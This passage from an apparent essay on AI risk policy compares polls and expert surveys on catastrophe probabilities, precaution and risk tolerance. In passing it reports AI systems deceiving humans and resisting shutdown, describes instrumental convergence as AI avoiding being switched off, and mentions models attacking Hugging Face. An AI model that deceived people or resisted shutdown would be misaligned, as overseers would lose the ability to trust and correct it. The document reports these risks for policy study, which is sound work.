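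Earlier questions can influence later ones too. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for a progressive advocacy group, 63% agreed that AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, such as developing biological weapons or blackmailing users. The next question was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and anyone who had just been thinking about biological weapons was more likely to say yes.

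### Whether informed people want more caution

Polls of a poorly informed public might understate support for precaution if people become more cautious as they learn about AI. The Future of Life Institute tested its poll respondents on what AI can already do. The 24% who scored highest were more worried than the rest, and 79% of them considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the test partly measured whether people had heard about the dangers, since the correct answers included that AI can deceive humans and resist being shut down.

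Other signs of knowledge, however, were linked to more support for unrestricted development. People who described their knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support it, at 46%, as were people who used AI every day, at 39%. These groups may understand the technology better, have more to gain from it, or just feel more confident. A poll taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right, or how the rest of the public's views would change if they learned what these groups know.

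Polls also conflict on age. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the share more concerned than excited rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 or over. But AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned than those 60 or over. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had improved for two years and then worsened, especially among young adults. The age difference may therefore depend on the question asked, or it may be disappearing.

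### Britain and other countries

British polls show similar support for strict rules, although the most quoted ones also come from campaigners. PauseAI, a group that wants to pause development of the most powerful systems, lists a YouGov poll commissioned in early 2025 by ControlAI, another campaign group. In that poll, 87% of Britons backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. In another British poll on PauseAI's list, 83% said governments should require companies to prove their models safe before releasing them.

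These results are strong evidence that Britons like the idea of proof before release. They are weaker evidence that Britons would choose it over a rule that allows some risk, because the question, as PauseAI reports it, doesn't mention any drawbacks or alternative rules. PauseAI campaigns for a pause, so it also has little reason to list polls that went against it.

A survey by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), which has the opposite outlook, produced more mixed results. The Center belongs to ITIF, the think tank that argued against precaution for AI in 2019. Only 21% of the British adults surveyed thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% had not known that leading AI companies were trying. But a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the survey that more people considered bad than good. The lack of enthusiasm for superintelligence is probably a sound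 finding, since sponsors on both sides found it. It doesn't extend to AI research in general, and many people had clearly not thought about superintelligence before being asked.

More recent British surveys find that the public is worried about AI, though often about its effects on work. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, reports that people are worried about AI and want it controlled. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten are worried about the economic effects and one in five expect civil unrest. A September 2026 YouGov article is titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

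Britain is also more cautious about AI than many other countries, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), which compares it with a 32-country average. In the same survey, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Even so, the desire for transparency and control is widespread. On one question about this, the average was 80%, and Britain's figure was somewhat higher.

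American and British polls therefore can't substitute for public agreement worldwide. A published model is available in all these countries, and an epidemic could reach all of them, so a standard based only on opinion in the developer's country would leave out the views of most people at risk.

### How much voters care

Support for strict rules may have little political effect if voters care more about other issues. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't rank AI in their top two.

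These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or smaller, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on voters' political priorities.

One explanation is that many people don't fully believe what they tell pollsters about extinction, since their answer has no consequences for them. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Others may believe the danger is real but feel powerless. Theusch, the truck driver, mentioned the film *The Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Some may also see little point in voting on the issue, since 39% of adults in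 the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Voters can give AI risk low priority without accepting it. A poll question that lets them name only two issues misses any they would rank third, and someone worried about next month's rent can still want the government to prevent an epidemic. But the low priority means that politicians can ignore the polls with little political risk, and that many voters have not thought hard about the trade-offs.

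Opinions like these can change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that ending it was unpopular, but it was hard to tell from them how much it would hurt Republicans. An AI accident could have a similar effect on public opinion, and a government that wrote its rules immediately afterwards might make them much stricter than voters would want in calmer times.

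The June figure may be out of date, since it came before the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings. By October AI had become an important issue in the midterm elections, though much of the attention went to data centres. The share of Americans who would oppose one in their community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, partly because people blame data centres for higher electricity bills. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed.

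### What people accept by using AI

More than a billion people now use AI, and a defender of rapid release could argue that their behaviour is better evidence of what they want than their answers to pollsters. Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. By that reasoning, people who keep using a product they call dangerous may accept the danger.

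AI use has grown while public opinion of AI has worsened. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Quinnipiac's March 2026 edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported both rising use and worsening opinion. According to the technology site TechSpot, that poll of 1,397 adults found that 27% had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier.

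The argument has some force for risks that fall on users themselves. Someone who keeps using a chatbot after getting a few wrong answers presumably thinks the help is worth the mistakes. But users may not know about every risk, such as what a company does with their data, and some have no choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use it.

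People's use of AI is almost no evidence of whether they accept its risks to society. Suppose a nurse believes there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and would vote to stop its development. Giving up a chatbot that saves an hour of paperwork a day would leave that chance at 5%, because one customer in a billion makes no noticeable difference to what developers do. The nurse can reasonably keep using the chatbot and still vote to stop development, just as a driver can support a petrol tax. Present use also involves only existing products, so it can't show that people consent to a superintelligence.

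Similarly, people who limit their own AI use would not necessarily hold back a model because of a small risk of an epidemic. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in Britain deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Using AI less is a way to protect their own data. Kate Devlin, a professor at the university, argues that people need meaningful ways to consent to AI and to opt out of it, but opting out would not protect them from an outbreak.

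Widespread use shows that AI has benefits people would miss. It is therefore evidence about what people lose by waiting, and a good reason to distinguish withdrawing a model that people rely on from delaying one that nobody has used yet.

### The probability people would accept

PauseAI cites a survey by the research company Public First in which Britons put the chance that AI will drive humans extinct at 9%. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, about two-thirds of Americans thought there was more than a 60% chance that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

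These figures are people's estimates of the danger, not the most risk they would accept. Britons who put the risk at 9% have not agreed to run it, since they were not choosing whether AI development should continue. The American figure also assumes that proper safeguards are missing, so it can't show how much risk people would accept once a developer had added them.

To find out what people would accept, a pollster would have to specify the harm, the benefits, the alternative and who bears the risk. For the virus model, the pollster might ask what yearly chance of an outbreak with a million deaths people would accept in return for faster office work, and whether their answer would change if the model also helped scientists develop vaccines. Researchers have asked the public similar questions about self-driving cars, and a few studies have asked both the public and experts about AI. People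 often find it hard to distinguish one chance in ten thousand from one in a million, so the answers need careful checking. A pollster could do this by asking different groups about different probabilities and seeing whether support for release falls as the risk rises.

Public deliberation gives people more time and information than a poll does. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that won broad support, which showed that a company can turn public preferences into instructions for a model. But the voting platform didn't let participants reply to one another. They also voted on how a chatbot should behave, not on whether to release it or how much risk to accept.

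A citizens' panel on release could go further. Its members could hear from the biologists who disagree about the virus answers, learn how a delay would harm the model's customers, and argue with one another before each wrote down the largest risk they would accept. The organiser would still choose the experts and briefing papers, and those choices could influence the result as much as a poll's wording does. If the developer or a campaign group organised the panel, advisers from the other side would need to check what its members read and heard.

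## What experts expect, and how they differ from the public

The experts who might brief a citizens' panel also disagree with one another. Recent surveys put the chance of an AI catastrophe from less than one in a thousand to more than one in five. Much of that range comes from the surveys defining catastrophe differently. In one it means the deaths of a tenth of humanity, while in another it can mean $100 billion of losses.

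### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Its panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years.

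The institute asked for forecasts under different scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
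| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes that its scenario comes true, so neither is the panel's overall estimate. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would estimate a 6% chance by 2100.

The forecasters thought rapid progress was more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments to adopt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A low forecast of risk from someone who expects such precautions is not evidence that they are unnecessary.

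Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher figures. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The experts were given a list of 24 risks, and for each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equally grave harm that can't be measured in money, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

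The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments add no new precautions. They also estimated the chances if both make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows four of the most severe risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
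| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Adding these figures together could count the same disaster under several headings. For example, an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help would involve both a dangerous capability and a weapon. The list also includes harms such as unemployment, which a rule about releasing individual models would do little to prevent.

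The drop between the two columns may be more useful than the totals, since the case for waiting depends mainly on how much waiting would reduce the risk. These experts thought affordable precautions could cut the largest risks by nearly half. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the precautions short, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

### Why the two sets of forecasts differ

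The estimates are closer when the events are more alike. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Together, these imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031, which is close to the Delphi estimates. An expert could therefore believe both that AI will probably cause such an event by 2050 and that it is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

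The comparison isn't exact, because the 15% covers every kind of AI disaster while each Delphi figure covers one. Differences in how the two studies summarise their answers could explain some of the remaining gap. The institute reports medians, while the Delphi study reports averages, which a few very high estimates can raise. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 2% but the average is almost 11%.

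The respondents also differ. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and asked them to rate only the risks they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Someone who has studied AI-enabled weapons for years may know more about them than a general forecaster, but may also have chosen that work because they were already worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

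However, superforecasters thought the smaller disaster was more likely than the experts did, giving it a 70% chance by 2050 compared with the experts' 62%. Their record of accurate predictions comes from questions that resolved within a few years, so it is weaker evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

### The 5% estimate from 2023

For several years the most quoted figure came from AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had contributed to major AI conferences and journals. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

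Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They think asking for a single probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Katja Grace, lead author of the AI Impacts survey, responded to questions about its methods in a 2024 article.

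O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They surveyed researchers worldwide between 20 June and 22 July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Another 4% named aligning AI with human values or keeping it under control, a category that overlaps with existential risk but that the team counted separately.

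The criticism of the 2023 survey has some merit. A person who has never considered extinction may write down 5% because zero seems arrogant, and the question doesn't cover the many other harms that researchers worry about. But the UCL question can't replace it, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could still name misinformation, which is already happening, as the biggest worry. The 3% figure shows what researchers think about most. A regulator who wants to know whether a catastrophe is likely enough to justify delay still has to ask for some kind of probability.

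### What experts want developers to do

The AAAI surveyed its own community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of the 475 respondents were students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research environment. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

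The survey also asked whether researchers should halt work on AGI until they have a way to control it fully. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed this. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either don't support a halt or think nobody could enforce one, so the 70% may include some who would welcome a halt if it could be enforced.

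In the terms used earlier, a halt until full control is a demand for proof of safety, while an acceptable balance of risk and benefit is closer to proof of tolerable risk. Most of these researchers prefer the milder standard, as American voters did when the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose between mandatory standards and a ban. However, the question didn't specify how much risk is "acceptable", and it concerned the direction of research, not the release of a particular model. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, for example, so the AGI results may come from fewer than 475 people.

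Tech Brew (2025) reports that, in what appears to be the UCL survey, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want speed. In the UCL data, they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't consider AGI inevitable). Expecting very capable AI can evidently make people more hopeful, more fearful or both, so it doesn't predict whether someone will favour precaution.

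Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to judge 27 precautions against four types of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The percentages below are the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four types.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would effectively reduce the risk |
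|---|---|
| Sharing reports of safety incidents and security threats | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment by the developer before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

At least 91% of respondents considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues had earlier surveyed 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, and also found overwhelming support for risk assessments and independent audits before release.

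These opinions are only about whether the measures work, and they assume favourable conditions in which the law requires the measures, companies carry them out well and competent regulators supervise them. An expert could agree that an audit would reduce the risk and still think it not worth a three-month delay. Only 7.9% of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey worked in industry, which would bear most of the cost. Three of the study's six authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, but Schuett and colleagues found similar results, which makes it less likely that this affiliation explains the findings.

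### Five ways to disagree about a release

Suppose a biologist wants the developer to release the virus model and a neighbour wants it held back. They might disagree about any of five things:

- **Likelihood:** how probable an outbreak is.
- **Severity:** how many people an outbreak would kill.
- **Benefit:** how much good the model would do.
- **Tolerance:** how large a risk is worth taking for that benefit.
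- **Trust:** whether the developer's filters work as well as the company says, and whether anyone would make it fix them.

The right response depends on which of these explains the disagreement. A trial with novices could bring the biologist's and the neighbour's estimates of likelihood closer together, and a small pilot could show how useful the model is. If the neighbour doesn't believe the company, an independent test might help, but another test by the company won't. No experiment can settle a difference in risk tolerance. If the neighbour would refuse a one-in-ten-thousand risk that the biologist would accept, someone has to decide whose preference counts or find a limit both can accept.

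Several studies have put similar questions to experts and the public. The UCL team took some of its questions from 2023 surveys of the British public, including one by the Office for National Statistics. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters in October 2023. Both groups rated the likelihood and impact, over the next decade or two, of 18 harmful scenarios ranging from loss of privacy to extinction.

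*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person saw 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71 that included hopes ("AI promotes innovation") and fears ("AI considers humans as a threat"). They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

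O'Donovan and colleagues describe two other comparisons. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them and members of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. In an April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center compared the American public with 1,013 AI experts. The table shows which parts of the disagreement each study can measure.

| Comparison | Likelihood | Severity | Benefit | Tolerance | Trust |
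|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Researchers only |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Indirectly, from preferred pace | Yes |
| Brauner and colleagues | Yes | As part of "risk" | Yes | Indirectly, from the weight given to risk | No |
| Bao and colleagues | No | As part of "risk" | Yes | No | No |
| Pew Research Center | No | No | Yes | No | Indirectly, from views on regulation |
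| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes | Fixed by the question | No | No | No |

### Experts see more benefit

Researchers and the public differ most clearly over AI's benefits. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Nine percent of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives.

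The two groups agreed much more about harms. Both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. After these, the public worried about worse customer service, while the researchers worried about people spending less time with one another.

The comparison is rough because the researchers lived all over the world and answered the year after the British public did. However, UCL found no substantial differences between its British researchers and the rest, and only a very large change in British opinion between the two surveys could explain a gap of 30 percentage points.

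Bao and colleagues found that scientists who see benefits in AI often see risks too. Among scientists, 41% rated both as high, about twice the share of the public (21%). Another 21% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. The public had more sceptics (25%, against 9.5% of scientists) and more people without a clear view.

Brauner and colleagues' data make it possible to estimate how much the disagreement about benefit matters. They put all ratings on a scale from −100 to +100, and these are the averages:

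| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Both groups rated the scenarios negatively overall, but the public's ratings were about 16 points lower. Brauner and colleagues fitted a formula to each group's answers to estimate how perceived benefit and risk affected these ratings. An extra 10 points of perceived benefit raised the overall rating by 6.2 points among experts and 7.0 among the public. An extra 10 points of perceived risk lowered it by 2.0 points among experts and 3.6 among the public.

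These formulas let us estimate how each group would have rated the scenarios overall if it had perceived the same risks and benefits as the other. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives an overall value of about −20, almost exactly what the public gave. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's formula gives about zero, slightly higher than the experts' own rating. Nearly all the gap therefore comes from the risks and benefits each group perceived, rather than how it weighed them. The difference in perceived benefit accounts for 13 or 14 points and the difference in perceived risk for between 3 and 6, depending on whose formula we use.

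If the same is true of real releases, evidence of benefit might bring public and expert views closer together than further argument about danger would. Developers could provide that evidence by running pilots with a proper comparison group. The results could also move experts towards the public's view. The Maryland trial of an AI tutor, for example, might have done this for anyone who expected students' grades to rise.

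### Likelihood and severity

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters rated AI's harms as both more likely and more serious than experts did. In their statistical model, the gap was about twice as large for seriousness as for likelihood. But the two groups ranked the harms similarly. Both considered existential disasters less likely than economic or ethical problems but far worse if they happened. Compared with experts, voters were especially worried about terrorists and others misusing AI.

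People can disagree about how serious a risk is for partly factual and partly moral reasons. One person may expect a cyberattack on a power grid to cut power for a day, while another expects a month. Or both may expect a day, but one may consider that more serious because a relative depends on a home ventilator. The survey's scale ran from "negligible" to "catastrophic" without defining either in deaths or money, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

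The public sometimes expects less harm than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's public panel gave a 35% chance by 2050 for the event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%. The German public also thought AI developments in general were less likely than experts did, but it gave higher ratings than experts to the statements that AI will destroy humanity and that humans can no longer control it.

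One possible explanation is that experts expect AI to do more of everything, including causing accidents in power grids and hospitals, while the public has heard more about extinction than about faulty infrastructure. The wording may matter too. People might think about how an event would happen when a question gives a precise threshold, but express a feeling when it uses a phrase such as "AI will destroy humanity". A regulator can't assume that public estimates of danger are exaggerated, because for large accidents, the more common worry in most industries, they may be lower than experts' estimates.

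### Tolerance is the least studied part

None of these studies asked people for the largest chance of harm they would accept. The nearest substitute is how heavily Brauner and colleagues' respondents weighted risk. The public gave it almost twice as much weight as experts did, which suggests that experts tolerate more risk for a given benefit. But experts also gave slightly less weight to benefits and started from a lower baseline, so the two groups' formulas give similar results at average levels of risk and benefit. The results would differ more for a scenario with high risk and little benefit, which the public would like less than experts would.

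These weights also come from a scale of impressions. A change in rating from 20 to 30 could mean one more death in a million or one in a hundred, so a regulator could not turn the result into a limit for the virus model.

The pace of AI progress people prefer is also a poor measure of how much risk they tolerate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters and experts whether the world should accelerate AI progress, maintain it, slow it down or pause it indefinitely, and voters preferred a slower pace. Voters also thought harm was more likely and more serious, so they could want a slower pace even if they would accept exactly the same risks as experts. To isolate risk tolerance, researchers would have to ask both groups a question that specifies the harm and the benefits, like the one suggested earlier for the virus model.

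The gap between experts and the public could reflect the public's ignorance of the facts, which would suit AI companies, or experts' recklessness with other people's lives, which would suit campaigners. The German results give some support to the first explanation, since perceptions explain most of the gap. But those perceptions include judgements about personal risk and usefulness, on which AI researchers have no special authority. For example, a nurse knows better than a researcher whether a chatbot would help on a ward, though the researcher may know how well it translates.

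### Experts don't trust the companies more

Experts seem to be more doubtful than the public about letting AI companies manage the risks of advanced AI, even though they know the companies better and sometimes work for them. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked who should manage these risks, about 15% of experts chose the companies, compared with about 26% of voters. More than half of each group chose international treaties and organisations. Voters were warier than experts of leaving the job to national governments.

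Other surveys of experts found similar views. The Decoder reports that 82% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought AGI should be under public control even if a private company developed it. Most UCL respondents thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Pew found experts were more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

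Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for addressing it. The experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Developers face pressure from competitors to spend less on safety, and the benefits of safety spending go mostly to others.

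This agreement makes it easier to decide who should bear the burden of proof than how much risk is acceptable. Someone who is optimistic about AI can still oppose letting a company check its own model. The American public showed a similar preference in the polls described earlier.

The survey answers don't measure how much experts or the public trust a particular safety claim. A study could test this by showing both groups the same reassuring test result, telling some people in each group that the developer produced it and others that an independent laboratory did. The difference in their estimates of the remaining risk would measure how much the developer's involvement reduces trust in the result.

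### Why experts disagree with one another

Some researchers suspect that experts who dismiss catastrophic risk are unfamiliar with the arguments for it. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements about the risks.

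Many experts were unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. It is the theory that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another concept is scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

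Field describes two outlooks among experts. Some regard AI as a controllable tool, think people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, and want AGI sooner. Others expect advanced AI to behave more like an agent with drives of its own, and want to wait. The cautious experts were more likely to be familiar with safety research.

But knowing the ideas may not have made people cautious. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in a fellowship on the subject. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

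Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading about the risks changes people's opinions. Each person read one of four texts, chosen at random: an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of the near future, a general warning about technology, or, for comparison, a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the texts had any effect.

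This is evidence that one good article won't change an expert's mind. It is weaker evidence against a slower influence, because five minutes of reading is very different from a year of working on a problem, and only 87 people continued past the reading. With only about 20 people per text, an effect large enough to matter could easily have gone undetected.

Part of the disagreement seems to be about the technology itself. Safety researchers were much more likely than academics or engineers to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% of all respondents thought AGI was too far away to worry about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the median expert gave a fivefold higher chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, which suggests that these expectations matter a lot. Two experts who agree about everything else could give very different estimates because they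 disagree about whether AI will surpass people by 2030, a question that will be settled fairly soon, unlike most disagreements about extinction.

The experts also agree more than the two outlooks suggest. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. This group may think that a 1% chance of disaster deserves serious work but that an estimate of 50% is absurd. Only 17% of the experts thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

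### Who counts as an expert

Every survey of experts depends on whom the researchers invite and who replies. The criteria vary a great deal.

| Survey | Who could take part | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Authors of recent papers at three leading machine-learning conferences | 120 of 8,000 people (1.5%) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers on an online archive | 7.6% |
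| Field | People with at least a year's experience, graduate training or a published paper in the field | About 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | People with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI risk | 20% of the invitations they could track |
| Brauner and colleagues | Academics with more than a year in the field and at least basic knowledge of AI | 139 started after about 450 invitations, which people could forward |

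Only 1.5% of the people invited responded, so the average could have been biased if worried or dismissive researchers were even slightly more likely to reply than others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, which may have attracted some people without strong opinions. Their voter sample is also small. Once weighted to represent American voters, the 396 usable responses gave about as much precision as 140 responses from a perfectly balanced sample.

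The experts also differ from the public in age and sex. About four in five of the experts in the UCL, German and American surveys were men. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study, the experts were 32 years old on average and the voters were 44. If young men worry less about new technology than other people do, some of the apparent effect of expertise is due to age and sex. Researchers could test this by comparing experts with members of the public of the same age, sex and education.

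People who build AI may not be the right experts on its dangers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted by Field, compares them with software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity. By contrast, O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI safety research has prioritized long-term, speculative risks over more immediate ones. They also cite evidence from other technologies that the people closest to the work are often more uncertain about it than those one step removed.

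No single group has all the knowledge that matters for a release decision. In the virus case, virologists can judge whether the model's answers are correct, and people who study terrorism can judge who might use them. Engineers can test the filters, and customers can say how much the office work is worth to them. A regulator who asked only machine-learning researchers would get an informed opinion about the filters and roughly a layperson's opinion about the rest. None of these groups has special expertise in how much risk other people should have to bear, so a regulator can reasonably rely on experts for the estimates and still ask the public where to set the limit.

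## How much risk counts as tolerable

A regulator that wants the public to set the limit has to turn people's attitudes to risk into a number. Since the late 1960s, researchers have tried to do this either by studying the risks people already run (revealed preferences) or by asking them directly (expressed preferences).

### Risks people already run

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, tried the first method in 1969. He assumed that accident records show how many deaths people will tolerate from a technology, and that these patterns last long enough to guide later decisions. For activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, he plotted the estimated chance of death against the estimated value of the benefit.

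Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote Chauncey Starr's three main findings. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The chance of dying from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick for other risks. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable.

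Otway and Cohen repeated Starr's analysis with the same data and got different results. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Without that point, the best fit had involuntary risk rising with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary risk. The two new curves crossed, so no single factor such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them. The points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, while another method gave about $100.

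Even better data on people's behavior would not fully show how much risk they tolerate. Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but not how dangerous people thought it was when they chose it. People also choose activities for reasons other than risk. Americans drove more as cars became safer, for example, but they were also getting richer.

The method is even harder to apply to AI, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and people's use of chatbots is almost no guide to the risks to society they would accept. In their reanalysis, Otway and Cohen still agreed with Starr that people accept more risk when they have some control over the outcome and can avoid the danger altogether, but they did not put a number on this effect.

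### Voluntariness, dread and novelty

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people directly how much risk they would accept in 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Each rated either the benefits or the risks of the activities, then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rated every risk on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, new and dreaded it was.

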